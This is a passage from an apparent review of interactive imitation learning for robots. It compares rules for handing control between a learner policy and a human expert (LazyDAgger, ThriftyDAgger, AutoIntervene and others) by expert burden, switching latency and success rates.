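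Results improved when Keller and colleagues disturbed the scenes, for instance by blanking a camera or rewording the instruction. The AUROC within tasks rose to 0.75 for velocity disagreement and 0.79 for the better internal-feature score. But the size of a score still didn't reliably indicate how much a disturbance lowered success. Mild image noise raised one of the internal-feature scores without lowering success. Of the disturbances that the action-part score detected almost perfectly, some lowered success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered success by about 40 points.

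This is good evidence that disagreement finds gaps in the training data. It is much weaker evidence that disagreement can identify which runs of a partly learned task will fail, and it doesn't cover warnings that arise during a run.

### A test that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would record many runs of the same policies without handovers and calculate every signal on those recordings. It would compare disagreement that is not combined with a risk estimate against predicted failure, lost progress, denoising loss, internal features and elapsed time.

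The recordings would need labels for when each failure began, because a score for whole runs cannot distinguish predicting a failure from detecting it as it occurs. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), is designed only to detect failures as they occur. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), Ahmed, Nag and colleagues labelled the onset of failures on a real robot. The operator stopped failing attempts early, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in those attempts, about two seconds, came after the onset. Their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.60 on the two real tasks, compared with 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation with equally few runs. They attribute the gap to how little of each failure was recorded, which suggests that the monitor depended heavily on what happened after the onset.

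Each signal would then get its own threshold, chosen so that all of them interrupt the same share of successful runs, say 5%. The signals would be compared by the share of failures in which they call the expert early enough to take over before the onset. With a switching latency of 14 actions, a warning ten actions ahead would be too late. The experiment would also need several hundred successful runs, because 5% of 200 is only ten false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

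The choice of runs matters as much as their number. If all the unfamiliar scenes cause failures and all the familiar ones go well, every measure of unfamiliarity will look like a predictor of failure. The test needs unfamiliar scenes that cause no failure, such as one with a new tablecloth, and failures in familiar scenes, such as when a vial sits badly in its rack. It should also include runs from early and late in training, since retraining changes both the learner's mistakes and how much the ensemble disagrees about them.

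## What the second threshold achieves and what it costs

A lower return threshold keeps the expert in control for longer after each handover. This should reduce switching but require more expert actions. Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from experiments with LazyDAgger. Those experiments changed other parts of the switching rule along with the hysteresis band, which weakens the evidence.

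### LazyDAgger in simulation

Hoque and colleagues compared LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger on three simulated robots: the runner HalfCheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged walker called Ant. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. Every learner began with behaviour cloning on 4,000 examples, and the results are averages over three training runs.

| Robot | Fewer context switches than SafeDAgger | Break-even latency (actions) |
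|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 79% | 0.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 56% | 4.3 |
| Ant | 46% | 7.6 |

The break-even latency is the switching latency at which both methods place the same burden on the expert. Since the burden is L·C + D, the break-even value is

L* = (extra expert actions) / (context switches saved)

LazyDAgger has the lower burden if a switch takes the expert more time than this, and SafeDAgger does if it takes less. In HalfCheetah the break-even value is zero, because LazyDAgger switched less without needing more expert actions. In Ant it is 7.6 expert actions per switch avoided. For every 100 switches under SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger avoided 46 but added about 350 expert actions (46 × 7.6).

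A designer has to convert the break-even latency of 7.6 actions into seconds to use it. For a robot that acts ten times a second, it is 0.76 seconds. Drivers of automated cars needed 2.72 seconds on average to regain control. If a person supervising such a robot needed about as long, avoiding switches would save much more time than the extra actions take. But if each action takes ten seconds, each switch would have to take the expert more than 76 seconds for the extra actions to be worthwhile.

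The break-even latency also does not measure how much the learner improved with the expert's help. In Ant, SafeDAgger used far fewer expert actions than LazyDAgger, so its burden was lower at small latencies, but its learner ended up worse than those of all the other methods, including plain behaviour cloning. Hoque and colleagues suspect that SafeDAgger ended interventions too early.

### Smoothing and folding fabric

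In the next test, a simulated robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth by picking it up at one point and pulling. The learner had trained on one kind of cloth and had to adapt to another, which was stretchier and a different colour. The expert was a program that pulled the corners into place one by one. LazyDAgger again needed fewer switches but more expert actions. The break-even latency was 1.5, so SafeDAgger would have been less burdensome if a switch took as long as one pull.

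Hoque and colleagues then ran a physical test with a human expert. A robot arm had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it with the workspace and fold it into a triangle. The learner was trained by behavior cloning on 20 demonstrations and was not trained further, so the test measured only how often it succeeded with the expert's help. Each method had ten trials, and a trial counted as a failure if the task was not finished within 15 actions. The figures for switches and actions are totals over the ten trials.

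| | Successes | Context switches | Expert actions | Learner actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no expert | 0/10 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2/10 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8/10 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

LazyDAgger used nine more expert actions than SafeDAgger but 32 fewer switches, so the break-even latency is 9/32, or about 0.28. At L = 1, the total burden is 87 for SafeDAgger and 64 for LazyDAgger. The gap is wider per successful fold. Even if switching took no time, the expert would have taken 17 actions per success under SafeDAgger and about five under LazyDAgger.

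SafeDAgger's interventions lasted about 1.3 actions each, compared with about four for LazyDAgger. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures were trials that ran out of actions. The expert would improve the cloth a little before the learner took over again, and progress was too slow to finish the task. No LazyDAgger trial failed this way. Its two failures and SafeDAgger's other three happened because the system did not call the expert when the learner was making a large error, a problem that a different return rule can't prevent.

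The difference between eight successes and two is too large to attribute to chance, even with ten trials each. But the expert took 48% of all actions under LazyDAgger and 24% under SafeDAgger, so some of the improvement may come from a person doing more of the folding.

### What the fabric results don't show

In each fabric task, the two thresholds were equal (0.001 in the simulation and 0.004 in the physical test), so there was no hysteresis band to account for these results.

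Hoque and colleagues state that both methods used the same criterion for calling the expert in the physical test, and they added no noise to the expert's actions. The gains therefore came from using measured discrepancy instead of the classifier's prediction to decide when to return control to the learner. In the simulated fabric task, LazyDAgger also added noise, so the cause there is less certain, but it still wasn't a gap between the two thresholds.

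Only the three walking and running tasks had a return threshold below the handover threshold. In those tasks, LazyDAgger also differed from SafeDAgger in other ways, any of which could have changed the number of switches. It added noise, used measured discrepancy to decide when to return control, and had a separately tuned handover threshold, while SafeDAgger's came from the 20% rule of thumb.

Hoque and colleagues tested two reduced versions of LazyDAgger on these robots. One left out only the noise. The other used the classifier to decide when to return control, which removed both the measured discrepancy and the lower threshold. The full method's learner outperformed both versions, except on the two-legged walker, where the classifier version did about as well. Neither version shows the effect of the gap between the thresholds alone (see the following table).

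| How the system judges the return | Same threshold both ways | Lower threshold for the return |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's prediction | SafeDAgger, and LazyDAgger's reduced version | not tested |
| Measured discrepancy | LazyDAgger on fabric | LazyDAgger on walking and running |

Isolating the effect of the gap requires comparing two cells in the same row on the same task. The published ablation instead compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, which differ in both row and column.

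### How much the return threshold matters

The LazyDAgger experiments come closest to such a comparison with a grid of nine threshold settings on each of the three simulated robots. The results depended more on the handover threshold than on the return threshold. A very low handover threshold sharply increased the expert's burden because the classifier learned to treat a large share of states as unsafe, while a high one could lower the learner's score because the expert rarely stepped in. Lowering the return threshold slightly raised both the learner's score and the expert's burden.

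That last result fits poorly with the case for a band. Hoque and colleagues use "burden" here to mean expert actions and context switches, so their summary doesn't show that a stricter threshold for returning control reduced switching. The result fits better with a different benefit, that longer interventions give the learner more to imitate. Each setting had only one run, though, so small differences mean little.

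*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025), from an independent group, reports a much stronger effect on learning. The group trained LazyDAgger five times at each of several threshold pairs, again with programs as experts. The table shows the trained learner's score without help on three of the six tasks. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Handover threshold | Return threshold | Ant | HalfCheetah | Double pendulum |
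|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8,018 | 9,676 | 8,863 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7,963 | 9,561 | 8,953 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5,885 | 8,645 | 2,692 |
| 3 | 1 | 5,473 | 7,975 | 1,928 |
| 5 | 2 | 5,241 | 5,536 | 268 |

Halving the handover threshold from 1 to 0.5 made almost no difference. Raising the return threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the learner's score by a quarter in Ant and by more than two-thirds in the double pendulum. Hoque and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because the two groups tried different ranges of thresholds.

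But the scores seem to depend on how closely the learner must match the expert before it gets control back. The width of the band does not explain them, since the band from 0.1 to 0.5 produced far better learners than the wider band from 0.5 to 1, and the widest band, from 2 to 5, produced the worst. A single threshold of 0.1 in both directions might have done just as well, but Lemmel and colleagues did not try one. They also do not report the number of switches for each pair, so readers cannot tell from the table whether a wider band prevents rapid switching.

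Their other results show that a second threshold doesn't guarantee few switches. At the best settings for each method, LazyDAgger averaged 536 switches in HalfCheetah before the learner could do the task alone, compared with 109 for EnsembleDAgger, which has no hysteresis band. Biré and colleagues had found far fewer handovers under LazyDAgger than under EnsembleDAgger in their version of the same task. The two groups counted over different periods and used different versions of the methods, which is probably enough to change the order.

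Biré and colleagues also came close to testing the gap. When they searched for LazyDAgger's best settings, they set the return threshold by dividing the handover threshold by various numbers, including 1, which removes the gap. They chose 2 for the racing game and 2.5 for the maze. Because they were selecting for the learner's performance, this suggests that some gap did not harm it. They did not publish the results for each setting, so the effect on switching is unknown.

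### AutoIntervene's handover test

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) provides the best results yet for a rule with different thresholds in each direction. It uses policies that plan a short sequence of actions at a time. The system stores the camera views and actions from the learner's training data. At each check, it looks for stored moments that resemble the present one and computes two scores. Visual support measures how similar the camera views are, and action risk measures how far the learner's planned movements are from those recorded in those similar moments. On a two-armed robot, the worse-matched arm determines the scores.

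The thresholds are percentiles of the values measured in six demonstrations that the learner never trained on. While the learner is in control, a check fails if visual support is below the 5th percentile or action risk is above the 95th, and two failed checks in a row cause a handover. The learner regains control after two checks in a row with visual support at or above the 30th percentile and action risk at or below the 70th. This return rule is strict enough that at least 30% of the checks in a good demonstration would fail it, and up to 60% would if low support and high risk never occurred together.

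The system calculates scores differently depending on who is in control, so the two sets of thresholds do not form a simple hysteresis band. While the learner acts, the system searches only stored moments from about the same stage of the task, so that it doesn't mistake one stage for another that looks similar. During an intervention, it searches all stored moments, because the expert may have moved the task to a later stage. Tang and Zhi therefore calibrate the two sets separately.

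Besides running a seven-task training trial, the experimenters tested the switching itself on a real two-armed robot that had to open the lid of a box. In ten runs, they moved the box by 5 cm so that the robot's grasp failed and it needed the expert's help. In ten others, nothing went wrong. A handover to the expert counted as correct if it came no later than three seconds after the failed grasp. A return to the robot counted as correct if the expert had first put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. Every run ended after 60 seconds or five interventions if the robot had not finished by then.

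Tang and Zhi compared their system with adapted versions of LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger. RND-DAgger calls the expert in unfamiliar states and waits for W low readings before returning control to the learner. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates Tang and Zhi report.

| Method | Correct handovers (box moved) | Extra handovers (box moved) | Correct returns | Undisturbed runs with a false alarm |
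|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 10/10 | 0 | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| LazyDAgger | 4/10 | 0 | 0/4 | 8/10 |
| RND-DAgger, W = 5 | 8/10 | about 42 | 0/8 | 9/10 |
| RND-DAgger, W = 30 | 8/10 | about 42 | 6/8 | 9/10 |
| AutoIntervene without action risk | 9/10 | 0 | 5/9 | 0/10 |
| AutoIntervene without visual support | 0/10 | 0 | – | 0/10 |

AutoIntervene made no mistakes, although ten undisturbed runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. LazyDAgger missed six of the ten failures and called the expert in more of the undisturbed runs than the disturbed ones, so its classifier had evidently not learned to recognise failures. Once the expert had control, LazyDAgger never returned it to the learner, because the learner's proposed actions stayed too far from the expert's throughout the recovery.

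RND-DAgger had the opposite problem. Its ten disturbed runs had about 50 handovers in total, as many as the limit of five per run allowed. Tang and Zhi attribute this to its single threshold, and say AutoIntervene's separate thresholds prevent such rapid switching.

The test doesn't establish this, because it didn't include a version of AutoIntervene with one shared pair of thresholds for both directions. The ablations removed one of the two scores or changed how the system searches its stored data, but they all kept separate thresholds. RND-DAgger also uses a different score from AutoIntervene, and it called the expert in nine out of ten runs in which nothing was wrong. With a score that is often high during normal work, a lower return threshold might have replaced rapid switching with interventions that never end, as happened with LazyDAgger. Both versions of RND-DAgger also reached the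 limit of five interventions, so the results can't show whether a longer wait affects the number of switches.

One ablation of AutoIntervene suggests that separate thresholds are not enough if they use the wrong score. The ablation removed action risk, a score that compares the learner's planned actions with good ones, but kept a stricter threshold on visual support for the return than for the handover. Four of its nine returns were wrong, because the camera view could look normal again before the learner was ready to continue. Adding action risk prevented these errors.

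### Longer takeovers and the expert's time

Longer interventions take more of the expert's time, whatever makes them longer. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) measured the tradeoff between the length and number of takeovers for delivery robots on city pavements. They ran a navigation policy on recordings of 29 difficult stretches of driving. An automatic check triggered a takeover whenever the planned path ran into an obstacle or departed from the route a human driver had taken. They then assumed that each takeover lasted 0.2, 1, 2 or 3 seconds and counted how many were needed.

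The first three columns below show the results of their own policy when it drove without human instructions. The last column gives the switch latency at which lengthening takeovers by one row breaks even, counting two switches per takeover. For example, going from one second to two adds 4.5 seconds of human control per minute and saves about 4.2 switches, so it is worthwhile only if each switch adds a delay of more than about 1.1 seconds.

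| Length of each takeover | Takeovers per minute | Share of time under human control | Break-even latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 17.9 | 6.0% | – |
| 1 s | 9.1 | 14.9% | 0.3 s |
| 2 s | 7.0 | 22.4% | 1.1 s |
| 3 s | 5.9 | 28.0% | 1.6 s |

With two other navigation policies, takeovers also became rarer as they grew longer, but the human was in control for a growing share of the time. The first increase in length halved the number of takeovers, while the last removed only about one per minute. A designer who keeps lowering a return threshold can expect a similar result, because once an intervention covers a whole difficult stretch, making it longer adds expert actions but prevents few switches.

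These figures describe an idealised case. The takeovers had fixed lengths that did not depend on a second threshold, and no people took part. Because the video was already recorded, a takeover could not change what the robot encountered next. In practice, an expert with enough time to steer clear of a crowd might prevent several later takeovers, which would make long interventions more worthwhile than they appear in the table.

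### How to isolate the band

The missing test could be modeled on experiments that switch between two automatic controllers. In *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid robot switches between a precise policy and a sturdier one. The system adds up the estimated advantage of the policy that is not in control and switches only when the total passes a threshold, so a brief or tiny advantage does not trigger a switch. Removing only this threshold raised the number of switches from 1.85 to 31.34 per 20-second episode. The robot's tracking error hardly changed, and it survived pushes about as often as before.

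This is clear evidence that resistance to switching can remove many useless switches with little loss. However, the rule is not a pair of thresholds on one score, and the switching was between two policies, with no human expert whose time had to be saved. Another ablation shows why a rule shouldn't be judged by its switch count. Dropping the requirement that a policy be likely to keep the robot upright cut switches to 0.99 per episode, but it also removed some necessary ones, and survival after a push while standing fell from 95.3% to 65.6%.

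A similar test of the hysteresis band would use ensemble disagreement to decide both the handover and the return. The handover threshold would stay fixed, and the return threshold would be 100% (no band), 75%, 50%, 25% or 10% of it. The test would use no added noise or waiting period, and the learner would not train during it, so the policy would be the same in every setting. For each setting, the experimenters would record context switches, expert actions and assisted success, and calculate the break-even latency of each reduction in the return threshold.

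They would also have to separate the effect of the gap between thresholds from the effect of extra expert help. Lowering the return threshold gives the expert more of the work, which can raise success by itself, as it may have done with the fabric. Each setting therefore needs two comparisons that use the same number of expert actions: a single threshold set low enough to produce that number, and a rule that ends every intervention after a fixed number of steps. If the gap leads to fewer switches than the single threshold at the same success rate, it is useful. If fixed-length interventions do equally well, the benefit comes from longer interventions, not from using the score to decide when to return control.

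A second stage would train each learner on the same total number of expert actions, then test it without the expert. This would show whether a strict threshold for returning control produces better examples or just more of them. For LazyDAgger, the experimenters could fill all four cells of the earlier table on one task, using the same handover threshold.

Three runs per setting would be too few. In Lemmel and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, LazyDAgger's switch count had a mean of 536 and a standard deviation of 357. With that much variation, reliably detecting even a halving of the number of switches would take roughly 30 runs per setting. That is practical in simulation, where their runs took at most 15 minutes each. Five settings with 30 runs each would take less than 40 hours on a single graphics card.

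## Do switching rules reduce the expert's workload without hurting performance?

A switching rule can reduce one part of the expert's workload while adding to another. Halving the number of interventions saves little time if each one lasts twice as long, and an expert who takes few actions may still spend the whole session watching the robot. A fair comparison should therefore include the number of interventions, the number of expert actions, the elapsed time, how demanding the expert finds the work, and how much other work the expert gets done.

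Most experiments with switching rules count only interventions or expert actions. *Easy-IIL* (2026) measures the expert's share of all actions and has participants rate their workload on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. *BlenDAgger* (2026) also asks people whether they knew when the robot needed correcting and whether they were willing to intervene.

Performance also requires two measures, because a switching rule can raise one and lower the other. Autonomous success measures how well the learner does alone after training, and assisted success measures how well it does when it can call the expert.

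### ThriftyDAgger against three other methods

Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and the human-gated HG-DAgger on simulated peg insertion. Every method began with the same 30 demonstrations and had one training run of 10,000 steps. The table gives interventions as an average over successful training episodes and expert actions as a total for the whole run, excluding the demonstrations.

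| Method | Interventions per episode | Expert actions | Autonomous success | Assisted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 1,540 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 996 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 1,705 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 4,153 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

LazyDAgger required less of the expert than SafeDAgger by both measures, and its learner succeeded alone in 48% of runs, compared with 24% for SafeDAgger's. With an expert available, though, LazyDAgger succeeded in 11 of 20 runs (55%), compared with 17 of 20 (85%) for SafeDAgger. That difference could be due to chance with so few runs, but LazyDAgger's calls to the expert do seem to have helped little. SafeDAgger may therefore be the better choice for a robot that will always have an expert on call, and LazyDAgger for one that will eventually work alone.

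ThriftyDAgger produced the best learner and had the fewest interventions per successful episode, but it used more than four times as many expert actions as LazyDAgger. With the 2,687 demonstration actions included in each total, ThriftyDAgger used 6,840 and LazyDAgger used 3,683. The two methods had almost the same number of interventions over the whole run (84 and 82), so LazyDAgger had the lower burden at any switching latency. SafeDAgger had 334 interventions. Its burden was 668L + 1,540, where L is the switching latency in actions, compared with 168L + 4,153 for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger was therefore less of a burden than SafeDAgger only if a switch took longer than about five actions.

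As in the ablation, ThriftyDAgger's advantage may come from better timing or simply from more data. Hoque and colleagues gave a behaviour-cloning policy 1,317 extra demonstration actions, and it still succeeded in only 24 of 100 runs. That much extra demonstration data is therefore not enough, but ThriftyDAgger collected three times as much. HG-DAgger had more success per expert action than ThriftyDAgger, although its expert also had to watch the learner for the remaining 8,295 steps.

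The results were less favourable on block stacking, where ThriftyDAgger used more expert actions than HG-DAgger (4,196 against 2,858) and its learner succeeded alone in slightly fewer runs (52 of 100 against 56). LazyDAgger's learner succeeded alone in 40 runs with only 1,263 expert actions, and SafeDAgger's in 3 runs with 2,710.

On the real surgical robot's cable-routing task, the amounts of expert data were closer. ThriftyDAgger had 27 interventions and 347 expert actions, while HG-DAgger had 31 interventions and 301 expert actions. ThriftyDAgger's learner then succeeded alone in 12 of 15 runs, HG-DAgger's in 10 and a behaviour-cloning policy in none. With an expert available, both interactive methods succeeded in every run. This is good evidence that ThriftyDAgger can match a person's choice of when to intervene on this task, but a difference of two runs doesn't show that it is better.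 Hoque and colleagues did not test SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger on the real robot.

The expert's workload may depend as much on the expert as on the switching rule. Ai and colleagues had three people with different levels of experience correct a robot that was learning to hang up mugs. In the first round, one person was in control 34.6% of the time and the other two about 16% each. After three rounds, the cumulative shares had fallen to 19.9%, 11.8% and 14.7%. An experiment with only one expert cannot show whether a difference of this size comes from the rule or the person.

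### The card-game study

Hoque and colleagues also ran the only one of these experiments that measured what experts got done between calls. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics, each supervised three simulated robots doing peg insertion. They used all four methods in random order, for 350 steps each. Every method started with a policy learned from the same 30 demonstrations.

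Under the three robot-gated methods, participants played the card-matching game until a chime sounded, then switched screens and helped the robot. If several robots needed help, they waited in a queue. Participants did not play the game under HG-DAgger.

The table shows averages per participant. Time in control is the time spent operating a robot.

| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
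|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Expert actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Time in control | 533 s | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s |
| Length of session | 793 s | 613 s | 610 s | 626 s |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure of work. It had the lowest burden at any switching latency because it required fewer interventions and fewer actions, and the robots completed 80% more tasks than under LazyDAgger. Participants later rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5, giving similar ratings to ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger and higher ones to HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues suggest that watching three robots at once was hard, and that SafeDAgger's frequent calls were frustrating because they interrupted the game and often concerned very similar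 states.

The ranking of the methods sometimes depends on how workload is measured. HG-DAgger required fewer expert actions than SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger but kept the expert in control for longer, perhaps because the simulator ran more slowly when displaying all three robots. HG-DAgger also required participants to pay attention for the full 793 seconds. LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger felt about equally demanding to participants, although they found far more pairs under ThriftyDAgger.

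The card scores also allow a rough estimate of how much the interruptions slowed people down. Outside their time in control, participants had about 165 seconds for the game under SafeDAgger, 194 under LazyDAgger and 260 under ThriftyDAgger. They found about 6.4 pairs per free minute under SafeDAgger, 6.5 under LazyDAgger and 7.6 under ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, yet they played at nearly the same speed. Participants scored higher under ThriftyDAgger mostly because they had more free time. In this study, frequent switching seems to have annoyed people more than it slowed them down. It might slow them more in work that is harder to resume than a card game.

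The study has other limits. It had only ten participants, and each condition lasted only 10 to 13 minutes. Participants rated two aspects of workload, and only after trying all four methods. Nobody played cards under HG-DAgger, so participants were rating a different job there than under the other methods. The robots could also wait safely for help.

Even with ThriftyDAgger, the expert acted in about half of the 350 steps, so one person could hardly have supervised six robots that needed this much help, however well the calls were timed.

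### AutoIntervene's training trial

Tang and Zhi compared automatic switching with human-chosen switching on seven tasks for a real two-armed robot, such as folding a towel or packing a box. The automatic system, AutoIntervene, does not use an ensemble. In the human-gated version, an operator chose when to take control and when to return it, but the training procedure was otherwise the same.

Each version had two rounds of training. In each round, the experimenters kept the interventions from five successful runs per task. They then tested the learner alone in 25 runs of each task. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

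| Training | Autonomous success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| 10 more demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 s |
| Human-chosen switching | 68.6% | 179.9 s |
| AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 122.9 s |

AutoIntervene did better on average than human-chosen switching and used about a third less operator time. It had a higher success rate on five tasks and was one run behind on the other two. It used less operator time on six tasks, but much of the total reduction came from one of them, taking apart a pegged object (127 seconds against 287).

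Tang and Zhi think people returned control too late. The recorded intervention then continues into states the learner can already handle, so the learner gains nothing from some of the new training data. If this is right, a rule for when to return control can both save the expert's time and improve the learner. They did not test this explanation separately, for instance by cutting the end off the human-chosen interventions.

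The trial counts only the time operators spent in control. When operators chose when to switch, they also had to watch the robot, so the saving could be larger if they could safely look away under AutoIntervene. The results also don't include the number of interventions, so the burden formula can't be applied to them.

### Giving every method the same amount of expert time

*MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem that makes the ThriftyDAgger results hard to interpret. It gave every method nearly the same amount of human control time, about 115 seconds on one task and 128 on the other, so that the methods differed only in when the human had control. In both tasks, a real robot arm had to reach into a two-level shelf, push a cube past a line and withdraw. The cube was on the lower shelf in one task and on the upper shelf in the other.

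Each method collected its own corrections, and the learner then trained on these corrections and 30 original demonstrations. The table shows how often the learner succeeded without the expert in 50 runs of each task.

| When the expert took over | Lower shelf | Upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Never (original demonstrations only) | 52% | 48% |
| Never (extra demonstrations) | 58% | 46% |
| At random, spread over the phases of the task | 62% | 60% |
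| When the operator chose | 72% | 68% |
| When three policies disagreed | 84% | 68% |
| When one policy's successive plans disagreed | 82% | 72% |
| When MoE-DAgger's rule called | 84% | 78% |

Ensemble disagreement produced 76 successes in 100 runs across both tasks, compared with 70 for the operator's choice and 61 for random moments. The lead over random moments is probably more than chance variation between test runs, but the lead over the operator could easily be chance. Good timing seems to help even when the amount of expert data is fixed, and timing based on disagreement seems to work about as well as a person's. However, there was only one set of corrections per method for each task, so it's unclear how much another set would have changed the results.

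Comparing the successive plans of a single policy did just as well as the ensemble and avoids training extra policies. The policy plans its next 30 movements at every step, so several plans predict the same movement, and the system measures how much those predictions differ.

MoE-DAgger's own rule doesn't use an ensemble either. Its policy combines five networks, one for each phase of the task, and a router sets each network's weight. When the weights are spread out, the router is uncertain. This happens when the robot is in trouble, but also whenever it passes normally from one phase to the next. The rule therefore ignores uncertainty between neighbouring phases for up to 1.5 seconds. It calls the expert if the uncertainty lasts longer or involves other phases, or if the router moves back to an earlier phase. Calling the expert whenever the router was uncertain, without these exceptions,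 gave only 62% and 52%.

Heo and colleagues also replayed the signals on recordings of 100 runs without interventions, 65 of which had failed. They used each signal to select 15 runs per task. Of the 30 runs selected by ensemble disagreement, 24 had failed, and in 19 of these the first call came within a period that the researchers had defined as relevant to that kind of failure. With MoE-DAgger's rule, 25 of the 30 selected runs had failed and had a first call within the relevant period. These results suggest that disagreement is a useful but imperfect warning, though they don't show that a call would have prevented the failure.

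MoE-DAgger requires a task with a known order of phases, and someone has to label the phases in the demonstrations. The matched time excludes this labelling and any time spent watching. The expert kept control for the rest of the run after a takeover, so the trial didn't test a rule for returning control.

### Asking a question instead of handing over

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) reduce the expert's work by having the robot sometimes ask a question instead of requesting a takeover. The robot samples ten possible sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead. A vision-language model then judges which outcomes fit the user's instruction. If one outcome clearly fits, the robot acts. If several might fit, it asks the user which one is meant, and if none fits, it asks a person to take control. The method uses conformal prediction to decide which outcomes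 remain plausible, and it does not use an ensemble.

They compared it with EnsembleDAgger, which does, and with HG-DAgger. The table shows the average share of steps in which a person intervened. The first two tasks used a real robot.

| Task | Their method | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Place a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

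EnsembleDAgger required the most human help on every task. The demonstrations showed two good ways to finish, such as using the left or the right bin, and this kind of variation is known to cause false alarms from an ensemble. Yuan and colleagues argue that differences between low-level actions often don't affect the outcome.

Their figures may understate the burden of asking questions. A question counts as a single step, but a user who is doing something else has to stop, read it, answer and return to work. Under the burden formula, that would be 2L + 1 actions, or 29 at L = 14. People also had to label the correct outcomes for 80 instructions to calibrate the method, and calibration has to be repeated after the policy changes.

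On the cup task, the learner trained with their method reached 85% success, compared with 52.5% for HG-DAgger and 45% for EnsembleDAgger, all with the same number of training interventions. But their robot could still ask questions and choose among sampled actions during the test, and with these abilities it had already reached 75% before any training on corrections. Most of its lead therefore came from those abilities, not from better-timed interventions.

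### Sharing a few experts among many robots

When several robots need help at once, the system needs a way to choose which of them gets an expert, in addition to a threshold for each robot. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies fleets in which all robots share a learner and what the experts teach it. At every step, the system gives each robot a priority score and sends free experts to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if an expert is free. An expert who takes control must keep it for a minimum time, which, like a waiting period, prevents rapid switching.

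They judge an allocation by its return on human effort:

(M/N) · (total reward) / (1 + H)

Here M is the number of experts, N is the number of robots and H is the total time the experts spend helping. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and H was in hundreds of steps.

Suppose ten experts help 100 robots for a total of 20,000 steps, and the robots complete 800 tasks. The return is 0.1 × 800/201, or about 0.40. If the experts help for only 10,000 steps and the robots complete 500 tasks, the return rises to about 0.50, although the robots complete 300 fewer tasks. A high return therefore doesn't show that a rule has reduced the workload without hurting performance, so evaluations also have to report the number of completed tasks.

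The preferred rule helps stuck robots first, then robots in unfamiliar states, then robots likely to get stuck. But at the start of training, it leaves stuck robots idle so the experts can spend their time teaching. In simulations with 100 robots and ten programs acting as experts, this rule had a return up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives.

They also tested the trained learners for another 10,000 steps, in which the experts only reset robots that had failed. The table shows the number of tasks completed.

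| How the system allocated experts in training | Two-legged robot | Four-legged robot | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| By ensemble disagreement, then stuck robots | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| By their preferred rule | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

On two of the three tasks, allocating experts at random produced a better learner than ensemble disagreement did. This doesn't prove that disagreement chose worse moments, because the researchers set the random rule to use about as much expert time as their preferred rule but didn't match the disagreement rule. The result does show that leaving out a random rule can make a signal look more useful than it is.

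The preferred rule had a small lead in a test with four real robot arms and two people who co-wrote the paper. The robots had to push a cube to a goal. Because only four actions were possible, the system measured uncertainty from the output of one classifier instead of an ensemble. This worked less well than with programmed experts, probably because people chose freely between equally good pushes.

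In a fleet, a long intervention may also keep other robots waiting, which the burden formula doesn't count. Hoque and colleagues varied the minimum intervention length from 1 to 500 steps. A minimum of five steps gave a better return than one step, apparently because one step was too soon to return control. Minimums of 20 or more did worse because experts stayed with robots that no longer needed them while other robots stood idle. The simulation let experts move between robots instantly, and the best minimum would probably be longer with a realistic switching delay.

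### Failures that nobody notices

A robot-gated rule frees the expert from watching only if the expert can trust the robot to ask for help when it needs it. Researchers who study automated driving use the term "silent failure" for a fault that occurs without an alert. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* explains that such failures can occur when the system malfunctions or misclassifies something on the road, as when a Tesla failed to identify a truck before a crash in 2016. The driver then has to notice the problem unaided, which an expert who is playing cards or helping another robot can't do.

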